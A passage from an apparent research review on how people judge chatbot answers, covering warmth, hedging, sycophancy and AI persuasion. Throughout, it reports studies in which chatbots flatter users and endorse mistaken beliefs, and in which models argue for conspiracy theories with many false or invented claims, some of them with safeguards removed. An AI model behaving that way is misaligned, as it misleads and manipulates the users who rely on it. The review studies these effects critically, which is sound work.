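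These remedies do not necessarily help people tell true claims from false ones. The effect of repetition did not differ detectably between true and false statements, so removing it should make people more sceptical of repeated claims of both kinds. That would make them better at telling the two apart only if they encountered false claims more often than true ones.

The claims around a statement also affect how credible it seems. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* reports that people found unfamiliar statements more credible when they appeared among blatantly true statements than among blatantly false ones. This held for both repeated and new statements, with or without a warning. The result fits the finding by Collins and colleagues that people believe a speaker more readily after an expected remark.

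However, repetition is a poor stand-in for a chatbot's prose style. A chatbot's answers are easy to read mainly because they are clearly written, although they do repeat some claims, for instance by restating the conclusion at the end. A closer comparison is an experiment by Reber and Schwarz (1999), described by Calio, Musch and Nadarevic, in which people more often judged statements to be true when the colour contrast made them easier to read. According to a rival theory, people judge truth by how many coherent associations a statement brings to mind, and repetition strengthens these associations. If so, polished prose might add little credibility to a claim about something the reader has never heard of. This research typically uses short statements without supporting reasons, so it supports Maynard's hypothesis only indirectly.

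### Warm chatbots

Warmth could mislead users by making them more willing to believe the chatbot and by making the chatbot less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the second effect. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving their meaning. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version.

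The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it rose to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. After training on replies rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, so retraining itself was probably not the cause. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

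If these results apply to the chatbots people use, warmth is a slight sign of unreliability. Suppose a neutral model is wrong 20% of the time and its warm version 27%. Andy should trust the warm one's answers a little less, whereas he would probably be right to trust a warm engineer more. But the tested models date from 2024, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher don't claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. When they merely instructed three of the models to be warm, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent.

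*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested users rather than models. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some participants got neutral answers, while others got the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!". All participants could search the web or consult another AI.

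The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.030), which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. It raised the odds of agreeing with a correct answer almost as much, by a factor of about 1.9 (p = 0.057). The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, at about 1.1 to 3.9 for wrong answers and 1.0 to 3.8 for correct ones. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to overreliance, but warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, with no sign that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

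Warmth also did not detectably change how many questions people answered correctly, even when the chatbot was wrong. This may be because each question had four options, so participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The evidence for any effect is also fairly weak, because the researchers tested many possible influences on several outcomes. In their flood barrier experiment, a warm tone used alone had the opposite effect, perhaps because that assistant was arguing against experts rather than answering factual questions.

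In the experiment, participants who reported greater familiarity with AI and chatbots answered more questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do detectably worse when it was right. This counts against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users are more vulnerable, at least for factual questions they can look up.

If warmth makes people more accepting and models less accurate, both effects increase the number of false claims people adopt. Suppose a neutral chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 60% of each. She ends up with 48 true beliefs and 12 false ones. If a warm version gives 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones, and she accepts 75% of each, she ends up with about 55 true beliefs and 20 false ones.

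### Changing how a chatbot sounds

Developers can make a chatbot sound less certain, and people respond strongly to the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
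| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on about 25 judgements. The smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, though the gap between 4% and 92% clearly isn't. However, people had little information besides the phrase, and might respond less to it in a long answer that gave reasons.

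Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in a more realistic task, in which 404 people answered medical questions. When an AI search system hedged in the first person, participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, mainly because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who had no AI were more accurate overall than those who saw its answers, so the system must have been wrong often enough to do more harm than good. Almost anything that makes people agree less with such a system will improve their accuracy, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

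A hedge can improve discernment if the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and Andy accepts 80% of its plain answers and 40% of its hedged ones. If the chatbot hedges 20 answers at random, he accepts about 65 right answers and 7 wrong ones. If its 20 hedges cover 7 of the 10 wrong answers, he accepts about 67 right answers and 5 wrong ones. He accepts 72 answers in both cases, so his discernment improves without any change in his overall trust. Random hedges would carry no information about accuracy, like the pauses that developers build into some voice assistants to make them sound natural.

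Models can provide some information about how likely their answers are to be right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence that changing how a model words its explanations can improve discernment, and the change worked because the wording depended on how likely the answer was to be right.

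Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Similarly, in an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that adding an explanation increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, but both give the reader something to check besides the chatbot's manner.

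There is less evidence that making a chatbot sound less human helps people judge its claims. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, a human-like tone made no significant difference to how far the model changed people's minds. If emojis and compliments raise acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally, removing them should lower both about equally. The better reason to avoid a warm style is that some models answer more accurately without it, which benefits users even if they get no better at spotting errors.

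Well-placed hedges also have a drawback. Kubsch points out that experienced readers see appropriate hedging as a sign of a careful source, and may then trust the unhedged answers more. In the example above, the chatbot still gives three unhedged wrong answers. If the hedging leads Andy to accept 95% of the unhedged answers instead of 80%, he accepts about 78 right answers and 6 wrong ones in total. He still does better than with random hedges, but he is now more likely to believe each error the chatbot didn't hedge.

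## Checking claims against prior knowledge

Users can judge a chatbot's claims by what they already know as well as by how it sounds. This coherence checking can in principle expose an error stated confidently as easily as one stated hesitantly, and people seem to do some of it without trying. But it works only on subjects they know something about, and it offers little protection against a chatbot that fits its answers to what they already think.

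### An automatic check

If people check claims automatically, a false sentence should interfere with their task even when its truth is irrelevant to that task. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, tested this by having people read sentences while making an unrelated judgement, such as whether a word was spelled correctly. Suppose the sentence is "Snow is warm" and the reader has to confirm the spelling of "warm". If she notices that the sentence is false, this should incline her towards "no" and slow her "yes". In two experiments, false sentences did slow "yes" responses. Kubsch cites this result and a later one by Isberner and Richter (2013) as evidence that contradictions slow readers even when the task requires ignoring them.

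In two other experiments, Richter and colleagues found that people could reject false statements efficiently if they had relevant knowledge. This helps explain why interruptions hurt performance so much in the experiment by Gilbert and colleagues. The students knew nothing about twyrins, so they had nothing to compare the statements with.

People may still need some prompting to check claims against what they know. *Validating the truth of propositions* describes an experiment that recorded the brain's electrical activity during reading. False sentences produced a different signal from true ones only when the task had led people to evaluate what they read, whereas words that didn't fit together produced a distinctive signal regardless of the task. A spelling test also asks people to judge whether something is right, which may be enough to start them evaluating. If so, somebody chatting idly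 with an AI may check less than experiments using spelling tests suggest. A reader who slows down at a claim has noticed a problem but hasn't necessarily rejected the claim.

### Three answers about a bouncing ball

Kubsch illustrates what the check can and can't do with a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The AI might give any of these answers:

- **Correct:** the ball deforms against the floor, which turns some of its energy of motion into heat and sound.
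- **Plainly wrong:** each bounce uses up some of the ball's energy.
- **Wrong in correct terminology:** by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the rising ball, which dissipates a little of its kinetic energy.

Suppose the student knows that energy never disappears. The correct answer fits this and explains where the energy went, so she can accept it without further thought. The plainly wrong answer contradicts what she knows, so she rejects it almost as quickly.

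The answer about gravity is harder to check. It is right that gravity does negative work on a rising ball, and it doesn't include the claim that energy vanishes. The question brought to mind everyday ideas about energy, which the technical claim neither fits nor contradicts. To find the mistake, the student has to consider what happens on the way down, which is in neither the question nor the answer. If the ball starts with 1 joule of energy and bounces to 70% of its original height, gravity takes 0.7 joules from it on the way up and returns 0.7 on the way down. The ball must have lost the other 0.3 joules while it was touching the floor, before it started to rise.

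In Kubsch's account, people start this slower kind of thinking only when a claim seems doubtful enough to be worth the effort. Technical language and a confident tone can keep a claim from seeming that doubtful, so a student who knows enough to find the error may never look for it. Another student may look for the error and miss it because she has never learned that gravity gives the energy back. Researchers have measured the automatic check, but not whether people act on it when a confident AI is wrong.

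### Knowledge that is unused, mistaken or missing

People sometimes fail to use knowledge they have, which psychologists call knowledge neglect. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) had students read statements that included falsehoods about familiar subjects, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. Students rated such statements as truer if they had read them before, even when a later test showed that they knew the right answer. The researchers' statistical models suggested that people often went by how familiar a statement felt and used their knowledge only when familiarity gave them no guidance. Ye and colleagues found that repetition has less effect when people judge a statement's truth the first time they see it, perhaps because judging it makes them use what they know.

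Checking a claim against prior knowledge shows only how well it fits what the listener already believes, so the check is no more accurate than those beliefs. If they are mistaken, using them can be worse than not checking at all. A student who thinks that energy gets used up will accept the plainly wrong answer about the ball because it fits that belief, and she may also reject a true statement that the total energy stays the same.

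*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) shows how much a claim's fit with prior knowledge can matter. In the study, 1,502 American adults read health advice to a fictional patient from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. One patient wanted to lower their cholesterol, and another had chest discomfort. Some participants read intuitive advice, which was to cut down on saturated fat or go straight to the emergency department. Others read advice that the researchers considered accurate but counterintuitive. The first patient was advised to eat full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates, and the second, whose circumstances made a heart attack unlikely, to treat acid reflux.

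The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained, after setting aside what the other factors explained.

| What participants rated | Who gave the advice | Whether it was intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| How credible the advice was | 3% | 3% |
| Whether the patient should follow it | 1% | 5% |

Participants rated the human nurse's advice 0.40 points more credible than the AI nurse's on a five-point scale, and intuitive advice 0.34 points more credible than counterintuitive advice. When they judged whether the patient should follow the advice, its intuitiveness mattered more (0.28 points out of four) than its source (0.16). The penalty for counterintuitive advice did not differ detectably between the nurse and the AI systems, so people seem to have applied the same check to both.

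These comparisons depend on how surprising the researchers made the advice. Stranger advice would presumably have made the content look more important, and a less reputable source than ChatGPT might have made the source look more important. The researchers also removed anyone who couldn't say who had given the advice, so the source probably matters less in everyday life, where people don't always notice it.

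Participants may have been right to be wary. The penalty for counterintuitive advice was more than twice as large for chest pain as for diet, and an unnecessary trip to hospital is much less harmful than an untreated heart attack. Nutrition researchers also disagree about full-fat dairy. But if the advice was as accurate as Landrum and colleagues say, checking it against prior knowledge made people discount good advice. The experiment didn't test any clearly wrong advice, so it can't show whether people would have discounted bad advice more.

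Checking a chatbot's advice against prior knowledge helps users tell sound advice from unsound advice only if the unsound advice is more often counterintuitive. Suppose a user accepts 80% of intuitive advice and 50% of counterintuitive advice. If a fifth of the sound advice and a fifth of the unsound advice is counterintuitive, she accepts 74% of each, so the check makes her lose useful information without making her any better at telling the two apart. If three-fifths of the unsound advice is counterintuitive, she still accepts 74% of the sound advice but only 62% of the unsound advice. A chatbot that has learned from what people commonly write may well make errors that sound like common sense, which would put users closer to the first case.

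### People who know the limits of their knowledge

Some people may be better than others at withholding judgment on a claim they can't check against what they already know. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, measured how readily 99 Polish students admitted that their views on health could be wrong. Each student then read a dialogue in which an AI gave advice about exercise and mental health. One version was accurate. In another, the AI said that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can fully replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. In the most extreme version, it said that contracting muscles produce electromagnetic fields that realign the brain's pathways.

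| Dialogue | Average credibility (out of 7) | Correlation between humility and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | −.04 |
| Moderately pseudoscientific | 3.73 | −.39 |
| Strongly pseudoscientific | 3.36 | −.46 |

Humbler students were more sceptical of the pseudoscience than less humble students but about as accepting of the accurate advice, which is what we would want from a filter for false claims. Believing that an AI had taken part in the dialogue made no detectable difference to how credible students found it.

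The evidence for this pattern is fragile, however. Only 33 students read each dialogue, and the correlations for the accurate and strongly pseudoscientific versions did not differ significantly (p = .074). A combined analysis of both pseudoscientific dialogues found a significant difference from the accurate one (p = .002), but Rządeczka and colleagues call this suggestive. Because the study used a single dialogue of each kind, the pattern could also be due to some peculiarity of the texts. Humbler students may also have known more about health, which the researchers didn't measure.

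They also conclude from the similar ratings of the two pseudoscientific dialogues that people recognize pseudoscience but don't notice how extreme it is. The sample is too small to support this. Based on the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.1 points, so students may have found the dialogue about muscle fields a full point less credible than the one about detoxifying the brain.

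### Why agreement gets through

A sycophantic chatbot builds its answer around what the user believes. The answer will fit those beliefs even if they are false, so a user who checks whether it is coherent with them will find nothing wrong.

In a fuller version of their work, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

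The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the one closest to real use, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. Half of them apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who heard disapproval. There was no neutral chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval.

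Another of the experiments measured trust and influence separately. Its 801 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that they believed came from either a person or an AI, though the wording was the same. They rated the AI's morals 1.09 points lower than the person's, and its performance 0.56 points lower. Yet approval made people an average of 1.53 points surer that they were right, and the supposed source made no significant difference to that effect. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference, but people clearly did not discount the AI's approval as heavily as their ratings would suggest.

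Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is the information most likely to clash with the user's own account.

Agreement can also make people less suspicious of the speaker. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that the 1,083 participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one that affirmed their views or one that questioned them, or talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more certain of their views, while disagreeable ones made them less certain and less extreme. According to research on reading that Kubsch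 cites, readers consider the source when a text conflicts with their beliefs. Sycophantic answers create no such conflict, which may be why people saw bias only in the chatbots that disagreed.

### How a rational person can become sure of a false belief

Users need not be vain or biased for this to happen. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead somebody who reasons perfectly but is mistaken about how the chatbot chooses its examples. Their model has the following steps:

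1. The user sees some evidence and gives each possible explanation a probability.
2. She picks one explanation, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot.
3. The chatbot gives her an example of the kind she would see if that explanation were true.
4. She takes the example as a fair sample of the world and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a player in a game has to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The real rule is "all even numbers", but she gives that a 0.3 chance and "even numbers going up by two" a 0.7 chance. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two.

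If she names the narrower rule, the chatbot gives her something like 8-10-12. This is ten times as likely under her rule as under the real one, so her belief in her rule rises from 0.7 to 0.96. A second such example raises it to 0.996. She has seen only true examples and calculated correctly, but she is almost certain of something false. If she names the real rule, there is a 90% chance that the chatbot gives her a sequence that doesn't go up by two, which rules out the narrower one.

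Now imagine many such players. After one example, 73% of them have seen a sequence going up by two (the 70% who named that rule and a tenth of the rest) and believe in the narrower rule at 0.96. The other 27% have dropped to zero. The average is 0.70, exactly where they began. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of explanations. If h is an explanation, d₀ the first evidence and d₁ the chatbot's example, then

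average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

The average can't change because, across all players, the chatbot's examples appear exactly as often as the players' own beliefs predict. An unbiased chatbot would choose examples from the real rule, and 99% of players would have dropped the narrower rule after seeing two examples.

The result that players learn nothing on average depends on the second step. If all players named the rule they thought most likely, they would all receive sequences going up by two, and their average belief in the wrong rule would rise to 0.96. A sycophantic chatbot would then move the group away from the truth. It would move them towards the truth only if the rule they favoured happened to be right.

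Batista and Griffiths tested the model by having 557 people play this game with GPT-5.1. The players saw 2-4-6, then two more sequences from the chatbot. Each time, they stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be right.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
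| To fit the player's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players who used the ordinary chatbot grew slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong about the rule. Most players who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but they lost confidence in their wrong guesses.

More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, which is the experiment's main flaw, but the difference between that group and the ordinary chatbot group is too large for dropout to explain. About 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating. If a similar share gave no final rule, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule. The other differences in discovery are less certain. Players found the rule only slightly more often when the chatbot contradicted them than when it agreed, and this could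 be chance. A sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers", so players may only have swapped one wrong rule for another.

Players had no stake in these rules, and people may hold political or personal beliefs more firmly. Chandra and colleagues ran simulations that do support the idea that fitting answers to the user is itself harmful. They compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that invented claims at random just as often. The sycophantic chatbot produced false certainty more often at every rate they tested, because random errors don't consistently push the user the way she already leans.

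### Giving the check more to work with

Users can notice contradictions in an AI's output without knowing the subject. This probably explains why people relied less on wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*. A user can also ask the same question twice in separate conversations. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and that it repeats 95% of its right answers but only half of its wrong ones. The chance that the first answer was right rises to 88% if the second matches it and falls to 29% if it doesn't. Asking twice doesn't catch errors that the chatbot makes consistently, such as a popular misconception learned from many texts.

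A better test for sycophancy is to ask a chatbot to confirm each of two opposite claims. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot will probably agree with somebody who suggests that films are getting longer, and also with somebody who suggests they are getting shorter. If Andy asks one chat to confirm that heat pumps are cheaper and another to confirm that gas boilers are, and both agree, he knows that neither answer is evidence of which is cheaper.

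Interfaces can also make people think before they see the AI's answer, a technique known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to improve meals by replacing an ingredient. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to request it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people liked the designs less, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy thinking hard.

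Committing to an answer before talking to an AI makes people recall what they know, which should reduce knowledge neglect. But in experiments by Jones and colleagues, many people who answered first still gave up a correct answer after talking to the AI. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the results don't show how much answering first helped.

Kubsch also points out that the protection ends when people leave the interface that forces them to think. They could make a habit of writing down their own answer first, but they should do so outside the chat, because a sycophantic chatbot could simply agree with what they type.

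Checking other sources can supply knowledge that the user lacks. Fact-checkers do this when they leave a page to find out what others say about it, which researchers call lateral reading. Looking only at the list of references in a chatbot's answer isn't enough, because some may be fabricated. Kubsch cites an audit of research proposals that an AI had drafted without access to the literature, in which 44.5% of the references were fabricated. Asking another AI is of limited help, because it may have learned the same mistakes and the user still has to decide whether to believe it.

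People can also search in a biased way. Leung and Urminsky (2025), whose work Batista and Griffiths describe, found that people often search for terms like "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". The results then favour what they already suspected, and they don't notice or correct for this bias. Andy would learn more by searching for the running costs of heat pumps and boilers than by searching for reasons to buy a heat pump.

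Checking and searching take time, so people naturally save them for claims that seem odd. That works for the plainly wrong answer about the bouncing ball, but not for a sycophantic answer, which never seems odd. Users would do better to decide what to verify by how much a mistake would harm them, and to check most carefully the answers that tell them they were right.

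## Evaluating an AI's arguments

Answers that agree with a user seldom look odd, but the user can still check whether the reasons in them are good. Of all the checks, this one, called argument evaluation, should depend least on who is speaking, because a reason the user has verified is worth the same whoever gave it. People evaluate arguments fairly well when they have all the relevant facts. In conversations with AI they usually don't, so a well-made argument can lead them to a false conclusion.

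### Judging other people's reasons

According to the argumentative theory of reasoning (Mercier and Sperber, *Why Do Humans Reason?*, 2011), people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. Someone arguing for a heat pump can start with the first reason that comes to mind, because her listener will say what is wrong with it and she can then find a better one. The listener has to be more careful, since anyone could mislead him if he accepted weak reasons. The theory therefore predicts that people are one-sided and lazy when they produce arguments, but stricter and more objective when they judge someone else's.

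Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by having people judge their own arguments without realising it. In one experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument from somebody else. For one problem, the researchers had swapped the two answers, so that people saw their own argument presented as another person's. A second experiment, with 174 people, did the same. About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the swap, and the table covers only those who hadn't.

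| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

The overall rejection rate doesn't prove that people were strict, since they may have stuck with the answer they thought was theirs. The gap between right and wrong answers is better evidence, but it is modest. Everyone in the table chose between one right answer and one wrong one, and 62% and 64% of them ended with the right one, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to an article in Discover magazine, the people who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems, so those who remained may not have been paying much attention.

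People didn't seem to filter their answers at all when they produced arguments for them. In the second experiment, they gave a quick answer and then had to justify it. Only 23 changed their answer while justifying it and 141 kept it, and they were about as likely to drop a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%).

Trouche and colleagues also cite older research showing that when people agree with a conclusion, they accept most arguments for it, whoever makes them, and barely distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. A sycophantic chatbot argues for what the user already thinks, so the user will usually judge its arguments this leniently.

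### When the right answer wins

People can be much more discerning when one argument is clearly correct. Suppose Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

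In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people this problem and then showed them arguments by other participants. Across the main experiment and two close repeats, 127 of the 299 people who had given the usual wrong answer switched to the right one. None of the 44 people who had the right answer and could explain it switched to the wrong one. In the main experiment, people who felt sure of the wrong answer were no less likely to switch than people who didn't.

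When the researchers changed the problem so that "we can't tell" became the right answer, the same argument for "yes" convinced only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly. The people it had convinced in the original problem therefore weren't just responding to how clever it sounded.

Discussion helped even more than reading a single argument. In another experiment, 22% of students solved the problem alone and 63% after talking in small groups. All 11 groups in which somebody started with the right answer adopted it, including five where one person had to convince everyone else. In four of the 11, the person who started with the right answer wasn't the most confident member. The researchers excluded a twelfth group, which rejected the right answer because it held, defensibly, that a widower is neither married nor unmarried. When the students then worked alone on two new problems, 39%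 solved both, so some of them had understood the argument and not just given in to it.

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. When they could only show each other their answers, it spread little or not at all.

A correct argument doesn't always persuade people. Suppose a man buys a horse for £60, sells it for £70, buys it back for £80 and sells it again for £90. He has made £20, but some people subtract £10 because he bought the horse back for £10 more than he sold it for. Macchi and Bagassi (2015) found that people who made this mistake weren't convinced by the correct calculation unless the explanation also addressed the source of their error. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, answer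 that these people had no group to discuss the problem with. Either way, an argument seems to work better when it addresses the listener's own reasons, which a chatbot can ask about.

Mercier and Sperber also predict that people's opinion of a speaker affects how hard they try to understand her reasons, but not how they evaluate those reasons for a given amount of effort. They cite a preliminary experiment by Trouche, Shao and Mercier (2019), in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. If distrust makes people try harder, this fits the earlier finding that they judged logic better when the speaker was a corrupt politician. It would also explain how somebody can distrust a chatbot and still be persuaded by it without making a mistake.

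But the marriage problem contains every fact needed to solve it. It stipulates that Paul is married, so nobody has to take that on trust. Whether heat pumps are cheaper to run depends on facts about prices, houses and winters, and if Andy doesn't know these, he has to get them from the chatbot.

### How much of a chatbot's influence comes from its reasons

Much of the recent research starts from a 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in *Science*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. A chatbot then argued against those reasons, and belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average.

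*Just the facts* reports a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people that compared eight versions of these conversations to find which features mattered. The conversations still reduced belief when participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded by the AI overwhelmingly credited its rational, evidence-based approach.

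The effect survived when people knew the AI's aim, but it may have been smaller. Disclosing a chatbot's intent cut its influence by about half or more in other experiments, and this study could have missed a similar reduction. If its eight groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, and a comparison between two of them would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting a reduction as large as the one in the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (0.25 standard deviations). The British disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim.

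A chatbot can also reduce belief by questioning how much anyone knows. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when some Democrats thought the attack was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. The 789 participants discussed their theory with a chatbot, discussed something unrelated with one, or read a fact sheet. Discussing the theory reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other two groups. An analysis of the language suggested that the chatbot did this partly by encouraging critical thinking and caution as well as rebutting claims. After a second attempt two months later, people who had discussed their theory with the chatbot were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event, so they may have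 learned how to judge such theories.

In the largest experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The table shows how much other changes added to the effect, in points out of 100.

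| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o with different training by its developer | +3.50 |
| Sending whichever draft reply another model predicted would persuade most (open models) | +2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, and not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power for the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person's views or background | +0.43 |

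Telling the model to reframe the issue in moral terms made it less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. So did telling it to use deep canvassing, a technique political campaigners use in long conversations with voters. Tailoring arguments to each person may have added little because people tell a chatbot their objections during the conversation anyway.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to the number of factual claims the models made. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. However, they varied the models and their instructions, not the claims themselves, so something else that changed could explain part of the link. In a later comparison of several companies' systems, the instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more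 persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. Telling it to use facts and evidence therefore produced at least 15 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with at most about 8 and 2 otherwise. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, but they also produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, about seven times the average.

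The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that, for a given number of claims, inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, which didn't make it significantly more persuasive. But this raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive lying can be. In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI that invented plausible statistics changed people's views more than human arguments did. That comparison doesn't show how much the invented statistics helped, because an honest AI might also have been more persuasive than the human arguments.

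### Arguments for false conclusions

If people are good at evaluating arguments, a chatbot should persuade them more easily when it argues for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The first three rows of the table come from separate experiments, and the last three from a fourth experiment in which the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence.

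| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (out of 100) | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
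| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

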